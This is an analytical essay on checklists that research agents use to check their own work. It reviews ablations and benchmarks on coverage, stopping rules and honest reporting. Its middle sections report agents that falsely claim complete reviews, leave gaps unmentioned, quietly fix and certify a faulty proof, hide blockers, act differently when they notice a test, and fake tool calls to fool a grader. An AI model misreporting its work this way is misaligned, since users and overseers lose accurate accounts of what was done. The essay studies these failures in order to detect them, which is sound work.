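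The two arguments largely concern different kinds of items. The user asked for a report that covers ten insurers, compares them on five criteria and picks two or three. No search result can change those requirements, so the agent can write those items immediately. It may need to do some reading before it can tell what counts as "strength" and which figures are available for every company. Zhao and colleagues build this distinction into their system, which can restructure its concepts when the evidence contradicts them but can't delete a dimension that the user explicitly named.

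### One section or the whole report

Checking each section after it is written catches faults while they are still easy to fix, but it misses conflicts between sections, such as different figures for the same insurer. Finding those requires a check of the whole report, which creates another problem if the agent responds to a fault by rewriting everything.

Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, measured how much is lost when an agent rewrites its whole report at each revision. They had Open Deep Research revise its reports on 50 tasks, using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An LLM judge graded every version against criteria written by experts, and the team counted how many criteria the agent newly met and how many it stopped meeting.

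| Revision | Unmet criteria fixed | Met criteria lost |
|---|---|---|
| First, with no outside feedback | 15 to 26% | 13 to 16% |
| First, with feedback on gaps in the research | 35 to 40% | 13 to 17% |
| Second, with feedback on gaps in the research | 27 to 32% | 9 to 24% |

Without outside feedback, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and scores changed by between −0.5 and +2.4 points out of 100 across the three models. With feedback, the first revision helped a lot, but GPT-4.1 lost more than it gained in the second. Some of the apparent losses may be noise in the judge's grading. The prompt for revising without feedback gave the agent no diagnosis of what was wrong, so a good checklist might do better.

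Still, the losses are a good reason to reopen only the faulty section, as FS-Researcher does. The Report Writer can then recheck the whole report in case the repair has introduced a contradiction.

How often to check also depends on the model. Anthropic's software system originally had the evaluator check every stage. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and moved the evaluator to a single pass at the end. The evaluator still found real problems in the hardest parts of the work, but it was unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably. A developer who changes models should therefore retest whether each check is worth running.

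### What the ablations isolate

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures how the results change. Three of the systems have ablations that involve a checklist or something like it.

| System | Measure | Without | With | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Researcher | RACE score | 48.69 | 52.76 | Checklist, task list, log and structured workspace |
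| RhinoInsight | Wins on DeepConsult | 18.14% | 30.12% | Checklist, with its critic and outline |
| RhinoInsight | Accuracy on GAIA | 58.3% | 63.5% | Checklist, with its critic and outline |
| Choubey and colleagues' system | Highly actionable answers | 73.67% | 82.09% | Each agent's criteria for stopping |

The FS-Researcher result is weak evidence of the checklist's effect, because the ablation removes the control files together with the structured workspace. The agent loses its organized notes as well as its self-checks, and either loss could account for the whole drop. To isolate the checklist's effect, Zhu and colleagues would have to delete only that file and keep the notes, task list and log.

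The drop may also be smaller than it appears. The ablation used ten tasks, but 52.76 is the full system's score on all 100. On a sample of ten, with the same model and number of gathering sessions, the full system scored 51.18. If that is the right comparison, removing the workspace lowered the score by about 2.5 points instead of 4.1. The judge's marks for insight fell the most on either comparison.

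In another test, Zhu and colleagues merged the two agents into one that searched and wrote in the same session, and the RACE score fell to 42.41. The drop could come from losing the self-check between gathering and writing, which would support checking the evidence first, or from having fewer sessions for writing. The merged agent had only three sessions for everything, whereas the full system had three for gathering and as many as it needed for writing. The difference in writing sessions may explain much of the drop, since having the Report Writer produce the whole report at once also lowered the score.

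FS-Researcher's results also depend on the model. Zhao and colleagues reran it with the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, and it scored 48.03 on RACE, against 50.77 for the rival system WebWeaver and 52.60 for their own VeriTrace. They ran FS-Researcher once and the other two three times each, and they had an interest in VeriTrace doing well. But Zhu and colleagues themselves warn that weaker models stop too early more often and make more mistakes when editing files. A fixed checklist probably helps less when the model can't apply it reliably.

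RhinoInsight's ablation is better targeted. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepConsult, a set of about 100 business questions on which an LLM judge compares each report with one by OpenAI's deep research agent. Adding the checklist alone raised wins from 18.14 to 30.12 percent and ties from 5.88 to 30.88 percent, while losses fell from 75.98 to 39.00 percent. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from losses that became ties. The fall in losses is far too large to be chance on that many questions, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of a more detailed outline.

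The evidence audit alone brought wins to 31.24 percent, and adding the checklist brought them to 68.51 percent. The checklist therefore added 37 points to the win rate on top of the audit, compared with 12 by itself. But it raised the judge's average score slightly less on top of the audit (1.37 points on a ten-point scale) than by itself (1.66 points). The larger gain in wins may therefore reflect the number of ties rather than a greater benefit from the checklist when the evidence is well organized. With the audit alone, 40 percent of the comparisons were ties, so a modest further improvement could turn many of them into wins.

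On GAIA, RhinoInsight answered 60 of 103 questions correctly without either component and 65 with the checklist. (The paper gives the second figure as 63.5 percent, but 65 out of 103 is 63.1 percent.) Both versions answered the same questions, so the relevant evidence is the questions on which they differed. In the most favourable case, the checklist corrected five answers and spoiled none. If it really had no effect, each of those five changes would have been equally likely to go either way. The probability that all five would go in the same direction is

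$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

which just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If the checklist corrected ten answers and spoiled five, which is also a net gain of five, the probability of a split at least that uneven is about 0.30. The paper gives only the totals. If we treat the two versions as independent samples, *p* is about 0.48, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the checklist's effect runs from about 8 points worse to 18 points better.

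The gain on GAIA could therefore be due to chance. The checklist may still help there, since 103 questions are too few to reliably detect a five-point effect. The paper's breakdown by difficulty doesn't clarify this, because the reported accuracy at every level is below the overall accuracy, which is impossible if the figures cover the same questions.

The Salesforce ablation by Choubey and colleagues comes closest to testing a rule for when to stop. It used GPT-4.1 on ten sales briefings, scored against 124 questions that sales staff might need answered. Without the stopping criteria, the share of questions with a specific and usable answer fell from 82.09 to 73.67 percent. The agents also stopped earlier, making 224 public searches instead of 327, so some or all of the benefit may come from the extra searching. Testing whether the criteria also lead the agents to better material would require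 giving both versions the same number of searches.

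## Checking that the assigned work was done

An agent that stops when it has met its own criteria, like the ones Choubey and colleagues tested, needs a way to check that it has met them. The simplest checklist item for this is to confirm that every task on the list is marked complete, which FS-Researcher does after each gathering session.

### Reading back the agent's own marks

This item takes little effort to check, and it catches tasks that the agent started and then forgot. A short program could catch them just as well by searching the task list for "pending" and "in progress".

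The self-check can't establish much more than that the tasks are marked complete, because the same agent wrote the tasks and marked them. Suppose an agent working on the insurance report lists the task "collect Ping An's dividends for the past five years", opens the annual reports for three of those years and marks the task complete. At the self-check, it finds the mark and answers yes. The answer matches the file, but two years of dividends are still missing. In a later session, the agent has even less reason to doubt the mark.

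The log in the workspace has the same weakness. The agent writes it, so an entry about five annual reports only repeats the agent's own claim.

### Comparing claims of work with the trace

A stronger item makes the agent compare each statement about its work with the trace. For the Ping An task, the comparison would go like this:

1. Write down the statement, such as "read the annual reports for 2020 to 2024".
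2. Work out which tool calls must exist if it is true. Here there should be five fetches, one for each report.
3. Look at what each call returned. A fetch that produced a login page or an error message doesn't count as reading.
4. Do the missing work, or cut the statement down to what the trace shows.

Code can do most of the second and third steps, and probably has to, because the trace of a long run holds far more text than the agent can sensibly reread. A program can reduce the trace to an index with one line per call, giving the address and the amount of text returned.

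### How OverclaimBench works

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of how far agents' accounts of their work differ from their traces. It introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five scenarios in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief.

| Scenario | What the agent must do | Files | Planted defects | Share of the smallest context window |
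|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Assess the risks in a billing service | 100 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Infrastructure review | Assess the security of an infrastructure configuration and say what to fix first | 100 | 1 | 10.7% |
| Release check | Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 | 20.0% |
| Proof review | Decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 | 76.2% |
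| Sprint planning | Turn a software team's backlog into a plan for its next work period | 519 | 3 | 26.7% |

The planted defects are faults that the team put into the files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

All the tasks were feasible. The tools worked, and the last column shows that the files for any one scenario fit comfortably into the context window of every proprietary model. The whole security audit came to about 17,000 tokens. The prompts also asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review, so they had an obvious place to mention any gaps.

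The team tested eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line software and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code. There were 1,140 runs, 20 for each model in each scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code.

To measure what an agent had looked at, the team first found the lines that occur in only one file in the collection. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in a tool result that the agent or one of its sub-agents received. A file name in a directory listing doesn't count. This standard is very lenient, because one line is enough for the whole file to count as touched. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines.

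If a run missed a file, an LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched files. It then decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or falsely claimed a complete review. When the team repeated the judging eight times, 91 percent of the runs got the same verdict every time. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily right, but this judgement is fairly easy for a model that has the list of files.

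### What the agents claimed

Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. Their accounts were misleading in 80.4 percent of those runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 and did not mention the missed files in 213. They admitted missing files in the other 152.

| Model | Touched every file (%) | Admitted the gap (%) | Left it unmentioned (%) | Falsely claimed a complete review (%) |
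|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
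| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

From these counts we can work out how much a claim of complete review was worth. It was false 409 times. It could be true only in the 366 runs that touched every file, and some of those agents may not have made the claim at all. The share of true claims was therefore at most

$$\frac{366}{366 + 409} \approx 0.47$$

So an agent's statement that it had reviewed everything was more likely to be false than true. The upper limit on true claims is even lower if the agent must have read every unique line. Only about 220 runs (19.3 percent) did that, so at most 35 percent of the 629 claims were true by this stricter standard.

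Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them.

The omissions are harder to spot, because every word may be accurate. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but compiling a file doesn't put the text into the agent's context, and the agent never opened 85 of the modules. Gemini wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 proofs against the minutes of a seminar, but it had opened only 21 of the proofs. A checklist can rule out verbs like "cross-checked", "evaluated" and "covered", which match no action in the trace, and require ones that do, such as "searched for", "saw in the search results", "opened" and "read to the end".

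The models also differ in how they mislead. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, while Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or denied it. A checklist item that only looks for false statements would therefore pass most of Grok's incomplete reviews.

Agents can disclose how much of the assigned work they left undone. In one proof review, Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the count for each folder, and called 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

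Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for why this is so rare, but tested neither. Training may reward the appearance of completion, since a grader that reads only the final report can't tell whether the work was done and may mark down a model for admitting that it wasn't. Or the training tasks may have been so short that models always did what they reported, in which case training never distinguished honest reporting from always claiming completion. Under either explanation, false claims should become more common as the work gets longer and more tedious, which is a bad sign for research agents.

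OpenAI had already tried to train the behaviour away after seeing it in its o3 model, by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still gave misleading accounts in 93.6 percent of the reviews they left incomplete.

### The defects they missed

Agents that touched every file missed 32.4 percent of the planted defects. Among agents that did not, those that left the gap unmentioned missed 42.0 percent, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent, and those that admitted the gap missed 76.8 percent. The last figure is high partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

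Agents miss defects mostly because they haven't read the relevant lines, not because they make false claims. They reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had reached their context, and 1.8 percent of the time otherwise. False claims are harmful because the user gets no warning. Of the 1,702 times agents missed a planted defect across all the runs, 993 were in reports that gave no sign that the review was incomplete.

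The defects that agents read but didn't report point to a limit of any check against the trace, which records what text reached the agent but not what the agent did with it. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model rewrote the faulty step correctly without noting the change, certified the proof, and stated that it had checked the argument line by line, although the trace would confirm only that the model had the file open.

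### Delegating the reading

Many research agents hand parts of a search to sub-agents. To test whether this makes the agents' accounts more reliable, Smyth and colleagues did 1,200 further runs with the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. They required the agent to use sub-agents in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half.

| | Sub-agents forbidden | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
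| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading accounts among them | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Admissions among them | 66 | 12 |

Delegation reduced the share of all runs with a misleading account from 46 to about 31 percent, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was still incomplete, the user was even less likely to find out. Delegation did not reduce the number of misleading accounts from Claude Sonnet 5, which gave 45 when it worked alone and 48 when it delegated.

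One plausible reason for the missing admissions is that the main agent sees only its sub-agents' reports, which may not mention what they skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, which the paper quotes, that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. A comparison with the trace should therefore include the sub-agents' tool calls, as the team's measurements did. Otherwise, the main agent may rely on a sub-agent's false claim that it read everything.

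### From file reviews to web research

OverclaimBench contains no web research, and its percentages shouldn't be read as rates for research agents. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

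The biggest difference is that a file review comes with a complete list of what there is to read. Nobody has such a list for the web, so no program can work out what share of the relevant pages an agent opened. But research requests often contain smaller lists. The insurance task names five criteria and asks for ten companies, which makes 50 findings, and a program can count for how many of them the agent opened at least one page. As in a file review, a program can also check claims such as "I consulted Ping An's annual report" by looking at whether the agent fetched the report.

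Research agents are probably more likely than the agents in OverclaimBench to lose track of what they have opened. The OverclaimBench agents could in principle have kept every file in their context window, along with the record of what they had opened. A research agent on its third session, or one that has compacted its context, may have lost that record. Some of its false statements will then be guesses about what it did, which checking the trace should fix fairly easily.

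### Real work with inflated results

An agent can do exactly what it says it did and still overstate the results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) studies this in conversations between software developers and coding agents on real projects. It first classifies 339 claims in agents' reports that a developer challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

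| What was wrong with the claim | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated the success of the work | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| It misreported an observation | 13.3% | The agent added four entries to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent named one component as the cause of silent audio without isolating it |
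| It credited evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check on an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims belong in two categories.

Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8 percent) were wrong about whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. A check that only confirms that each action took place would have missed nearly all the others. In the wrong-repository case, the agent did merge the changes, pass 225 tests and push the result. The research equivalent is an agent that searches for Manulife's prospects in China, finds one press release from Manulife and marks the task complete.

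The 3.8 percent figure probably underestimates how often agents misreport their actions. The sample contains only faults that a developer noticed, and developers are more likely to notice broken software than a file the agent never opened. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Someone reading a report on insurers has no equally quick way to test it.

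Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports, which one author annotated and another verified. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 percent), and 100 of those reports had two or more. The developers in the study had opted into logging their sessions and worked in public repositories, so they may not be typical users.

### How well a model can find such claims

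The same team tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unfaithful claims in a report when given the report and the trace of the work behind it. In one version of the test, the team simply asked the model whether it could find any. In the other, called FaithDetector, the model had to identify each checkable claim, compare it with the trace and give a verdict with evidence, guided by the categories in the table above.

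| On 2,356 claims from 409 reports | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 78.8% | 90.9% |

These rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. With the same model and the same evidence, the simple question missed roughly 195 of them and FaithDetector missed roughly 63. This suggests that "Is your account of the work accurate?" is a poor checklist item. Going through the claims one at a time is much better, although the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the categories or the claim-by-claim procedure.

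The true recall may be lower. The team scored the methods only on claims it had already extracted from the reports, and warns that its annotations may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector also worked as a separate reviewer, so the figures don't show how well an agent would check its own report.

Some of the false alarms occurred because FaithDetector was too strict. In one case, the agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file and had run successfully, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. A research checklist could cause similar trouble if it required the agent to prove it had read each page by reopening it.

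A more serious side effect is that an agent can avoid false claims by claiming less. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a help text in seven places when it had missed one of them. The right correction is to name the place it missed. Withdrawing the whole statement would also make the report accurate, but the user would no longer know which places the agent had updated. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators score excessive caution as a separate fault. A checklist can similarly stop an agent from passing by leaving things out if it requires an entry for every task.

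### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

Agents often fail to finish a task because something stopped them, such as a page that wouldn't load or a database they couldn't access. The user needs to know about these obstacles, and newer models aren't necessarily better at reporting them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

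OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A checklist item about obstacles may also help, since it too is an added instruction. However, the prompts in OverclaimBench asked for the scope of the review, and four out of five incomplete reviews still came with a misleading account.

The gains may also look larger in tests than in use, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time and argues that similar scores therefore mean developers are losing ground.

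A developer can find obstacles recorded in the trace without relying on the agent to report them. A program can list every fetch that failed or returned almost no text, and the checklist can include a question about how the agent handled each one that a task depended on. The list won't include a page that loaded properly but lacked the figure the agent needed, so someone has to compare the result with the task to catch that.

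### A usable form of the item

The item can ask the agent to complete a row for each task: what the user asked for, what in the trace shows that the agent did it, and what the agent did not do. For the insurance report, part of the table might look like this:

| Task | Evidence in the trace | What was not done |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of dividends for Ping An | Opened the annual reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 2021: the report would not load. 2020: no search |
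| Solvency ratio for AXA | One search, no page opened | The figure comes from a search snippet and needs checking |
| Manulife's prospects in China | Four searches, one company press release opened | No independent source found |
| Growth figures for Allianz | Opened five annual reports, each with a revenue table | Nothing |

The tasks on the checklist should come from the user's request rather than the agent's own to-do list, since the agent may have left something off. A separate check should cover whether the report meets the request's length and format requirements.

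The software that runs the tools should fill in the middle column, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents expected a grader to read their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Ordinary research agents have less reason to fake tool calls, but keeping the trace out of their workspace takes almost no effort.

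The agent must fill in the last column, even if only with "nothing", so that someone can test the claim. If the task requires five years and the middle column lists three reports, a program can reject the row without any knowledge of insurance. A model has to judge the Manulife row, because the trace shows that the agent did the work but not whether one press release is enough.

The agent can stop before every row is complete. If the 2021 report won't load after a reasonable number of attempts, the agent can close the task as partly done, as long as it notes the gap next to the dividend figures in its own report. Otherwise the user sees three years of dividends and has to guess why the other two are missing.

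## Checking that enough sources were covered

An agent can't reliably tell whether it has covered enough sources, because it has seen only the ones it found. For example, whether one press release is enough to judge Manulife's prospects in China depends on what else exists. A checklist still needs items on coverage, because thin research accounted for about a sixth of the failures in DEFT.

### Three things to cover

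"Enough sources" can mean three different things, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| What to cover | Sample question for the insurance report | How a gap can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Every aspect of the question | Is there evidence on all five criteria for all ten insurers? | The agent left an aspect off its own list |
| Every important source | Did the agent read each insurer's latest annual report and the main industry rankings? | The agent never learned that a ranking exists |
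| Enough independent sources for each claim | Does the claim about Manulife's prospects in China rest on anything besides Manulife's own statements? | Five news articles repeat the same press release |

FS-Researcher's coverage item has the agent check for both gaps in the notes and weakly sourced aspects of the topic, but not for the important sources in the field. The agent gives a single answer for both checks, so a "no" doesn't show which one failed, and the agent may answer "yes" after considering only one of them.

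Splitting the item is better because its parts need different checkers. A program can check coverage of the aspects listed in the request, such as the 50 findings in the insurance task. It can also count the publishers behind a claim, but someone has to read the pages to see whether they all draw on the same announcement. To judge which sources are important, the checker has to know the field or have a list from someone who does.

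### What the agent can't see

Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, describe the problem as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". Many of their 900 tasks require a complete list, such as all countries that meet certain conditions on population, life expectancy and measles immunization. Some agents stopped before they had the whole list. Others added doubtful answers in the hope of including the missing ones, so a checklist item that checks only coverage could make a report worse.

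An agent that could estimate how much it was missing could at least use that estimate to decide whether to keep searching. In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make this estimate, using documents of known length: 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning research. They showed six models some passages from a document and asked what share of the document the passages made up. Four did worse than if they had given the average share every time. All six tended to overestimate the share when it was close to zero, which is when stopping early does the most damage.

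Kim and colleagues then calculated a margin of error for each model, wide enough to contain the true share 90 percent of the time. They propose that the agent stop only when

$$\hat{c} - \hat{q} \geq \delta$$

where *ĉ* is the model's estimate of its coverage, *q̂* is the margin and *δ* is the coverage the user wants. For the best model, GPT-oss-120b, the margin on Wikipedia was 0.38. Even if it estimated its coverage at 100 percent, the rule could therefore guarantee only 62 percent. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the worst, the figure was 26 percent.

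Newer models may well do better, since none of the six is close to the current frontier. But size alone didn't solve the problem, since Qwen3-235B needed a wider margin than the small GPT-4o-mini. Estimating coverage of the web should also be harder than estimating coverage of one article, which has a fixed length.

The same models searched much better when they were shown where passages were missing. In another test, they had to retrieve the passages themselves, and Kim and colleagues gave them the article's outline with a marker in place of each missing passage. On Wikipedia, this raised the share of passages that Qwen3-235B found from 41.0 to 57.6 percent. The outline came from the answer key, which no real agent has, but a developer can use another outline, such as a textbook's table of contents or a regulator's list of reporting categories. That outline won't fit the question as well,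 so the gain would probably be smaller.

Without something like that, an agent's statement that it has searched enough carries little information. In the online shopping tasks of *CAVEAT* (2026), agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks, each time after stopping on the first of 88 pages of results. The test shops were designed to steer agents towards worse products. Ordinary search engines aren't, but their first page of results isn't a fair sample of the web either.

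### One agent's coverage log

Zhu and colleagues published part of a log in which an agent researching driver-assistance systems and the law answers FS-Researcher's coverage item three times. The agent was looking for the official texts of vehicle regulations from UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, and material from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

| Session | Is coverage exhaustive? | Reason in the log |
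|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No primary sources from UNECE or NHTSA, and little case law from outside the US |
| 2 | No | The agent tried to fetch the official texts, but its tool couldn't access them. It still lacked the case law |
| 3 | Yes | The remaining official PDFs were still inaccessible, but the agent had "cross-validated via reputable summaries" and official definitions |

The agent never got access to the missing PDFs. In the first two sessions, it answered "no" because it lacked a primary text, but in the third it loosened its standard and accepted a secondary summary as enough for a "yes".

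That may have been sensible, since the agent had tried other routes and a specialist's summary is often adequate for an overview. It would be inadequate if a question of liability depended on the exact wording of a regulation. "Cross-validated" also seems too strong. The log records one summary from InterRegs and one from ATIC, but they cover different regulations, so neither can confirm the other. The case law from outside the US, which the agent had twice listed as missing, isn't mentioned in the published entry for the third session.

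The log records the substitution, so readers can see why the answer changed and decide whether the summaries are good enough. But someone who sees only that the item passed would assume that the agent had met its original standard.

The wording of the checklist item makes this more likely, because the standard is impossible to meet and the agent has to decide how to relax it. If this run had the usual limit of three sessions, the agent also had to stop after the third, whatever it answered.

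A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the standard before the search, as Choubey and colleagues do for each research step, and by allowing a third answer for gaps that the agent can't close. The entry for the third session might then read: "The agent tried in two sessions but did not obtain the official text of the steering regulation. It used the ATIC summary instead, which should be cited as a summary." The agent can still finish, and the report's reader learns about the gap.

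### When few new sources turn up

Instead of asking the agent whether it has enough, a developer can count how many new sources each session adds. Zhu and colleagues provide the figures for ten tasks, with GPT-5 as the model:

| Sessions allowed | Sources saved | New sources per added session | Searches | Pages read | Cost per task | RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 28.6 | 32.4 | $6.10 | 51.18 |
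| 5 | 33.3 | 5.9 | 38.4 | 45.3 | $8.16 | 52.37 |
| 10 | 38.8 | 1.1 | 66.3 | 58.0 | $12.54 | 53.05 |

Each added source cost 18 cents when going from three sessions to five, and 80 cents and about five more searches when going from five to ten. A rule such as "stop when a session adds fewer than two new sources" would have ended the typical run sometime after the fifth session and lowered its score by at most 0.68 RACE points. On ten tasks, a difference of that size could be noise.

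The actual drop may be smaller than the 1.1 figure suggests. Some runs with a limit of ten sessions may have ended early because a self-check found no problems, and their unused sessions would lower the average.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the slowdown as a sign that the remaining gaps were shrinking. It could equally mean that the agent was searching too narrowly. An agent that keeps rewording a query about Allianz's solvency will soon stop finding new pages, even if it has read little about Manulife.

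Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that this happens in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*. They ran seven agents on three document collections in which people had already marked the relevant documents. In all three collections, the agents found fewer and fewer new documents and increasingly retrieved ones they had already seen. Yet no agent had found more than 65 percent of the relevant documents on average in any collection, and some had found less than a third.

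Searching further doesn't necessarily help if the new queries are too similar to the earlier ones. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. The search tool's first 100 results contained 70 percent of the right papers, and the agents found almost none of the other 30 percent. In one traced search, the follow-up queries narrowed to a subtopic and missed papers that a plain search would have returned near the top.

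So a low count should first prompt a change of direction. Soudani and colleagues built a controller that does this, using mainly the novelty of each search:

$$\text{Nov}_t = \frac{|D_t \setminus D_{1:t-1}|}{|D_t|}$$

Here *D*ₜ is the set of documents that search *t* returned, and the numerator counts those that no earlier search had returned. If four of five results had appeared in earlier searches, novelty is 0.2. The controller also measures how similar each query is to the previous one and to the original question, to detect repetition and drift. When the search stagnates, another model call diagnoses the cause and writes a substantially different query. The controller ends the search only when it judges that more queries are unlikely to help.

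With the controller, an agent called Tongyi-DR found 59.0 percent of the relevant documents in one collection, up from 48.4 percent, and used 34 searches instead of 78. Most of the other results were positive too, but one agent's recall on a collection of news articles fell from 52.1 to 42.5 percent when the controller halved its searches. Of the cases where the controller stopped an agent early, 30 to 41 percent ended with more relevant documents than the agent would have found alone, and 15 to 18 percent ended with fewer.

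Soudani and colleagues also tested giving agents a list of criteria and a running score of how many they had met, which resembles a coverage checklist. This generally helped when the criteria came with the question. When a model wrote the criteria, all four agents made fewer searches and found fewer relevant documents on both collections. On one collection, the share of relevant documents that Tongyi-DR found fell from 55.6 to 47.9 percent. A plausible explanation is that the model's list was too short, so the agents satisfied it too soon. A coverage list that an agent writes for itself could have the same effect.

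### The insurance case

An agent's conclusions can change even after it stops finding many new sources. In the insurance task, the number of saved sources rose from 24 after three sessions to 55 after five, then only to 59 after ten. A rule that stopped the agent when it found few new sources would have ended the research around the fifth session, before AIA and Manulife replaced China Life and Ping An on its shortlist.

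The four extra sources probably weren't the main reason. Over the same period, the agent's notes grew from 75 to 98, with more comparisons between companies. The published excerpts also suggest that the criterion shifted. The user asked about future total assets, and the five-session report relied largely on current asset rankings. In the ten-session report, the agent chose companies for future assets "and overall strength", and listed many capital ratios. AIA wasn't among the ten largest insurers by assets listed in the three-session report.

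We therefore can't assume that the later picks are better, but the change shows that the conclusion was still unstable when the sources had nearly run out. A developer could test for this by having the agent write down its current answer after every session and continue while the answer keeps changing. Soudani and colleagues did something similar to study their agents. They asked for a provisional answer at each step, on a separate branch so that it wouldn't affect the search. A stable answer may still be wrong, since an agent stuck on a narrow set of sources will tend to repeat itself.

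### Making the agent follow the rule

An agent given a stopping rule may still not follow it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) had small models judge each search result and keep a running count of the useless ones in their context, but the models didn't stop in response to the count. When the prompt gave them a budget, they stopped at the deadline regardless of what they had found. Their findings affected when they stopped only when the software disabled the failing tool after five useless results.

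Keeping an agent from stopping too early also requires outside enforcement. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that looked for ways to beat a baseline and tended to write its report after a single shallow pass. A prompt encouraging it to draw ideas from other fields changed where it started but not when it stopped. It did continue when an outer program rejected the result and sent it back. The software that runs the agent should therefore enforce the search limits and the required change of direction, and the checklist item should record what happened.

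### Comparing sources with an expert's list

None of these rules measures how much of the relevant material the agent found. Measuring that requires a list of sources that the agent didn't write, such as the bibliography of an expert survey. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven deep research products on the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, each citing 53 papers on average. The best product, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92 percent of the cited papers, and the worst found 3.15 percent. In a later test of three current agents, the best found 25.14 percent. These agents found more mainly because they listed more papers, and their precision fell.

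Results can also vary widely between runs. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had agents search for older papers on how a heart muscle protein binds calcium, and compared what they found with an expert list of 19 papers. In five runs with the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 found between 37 and 74 percent of the listed papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 5 and 37 percent. An agent checking its own work can't tell how its run compares with others.

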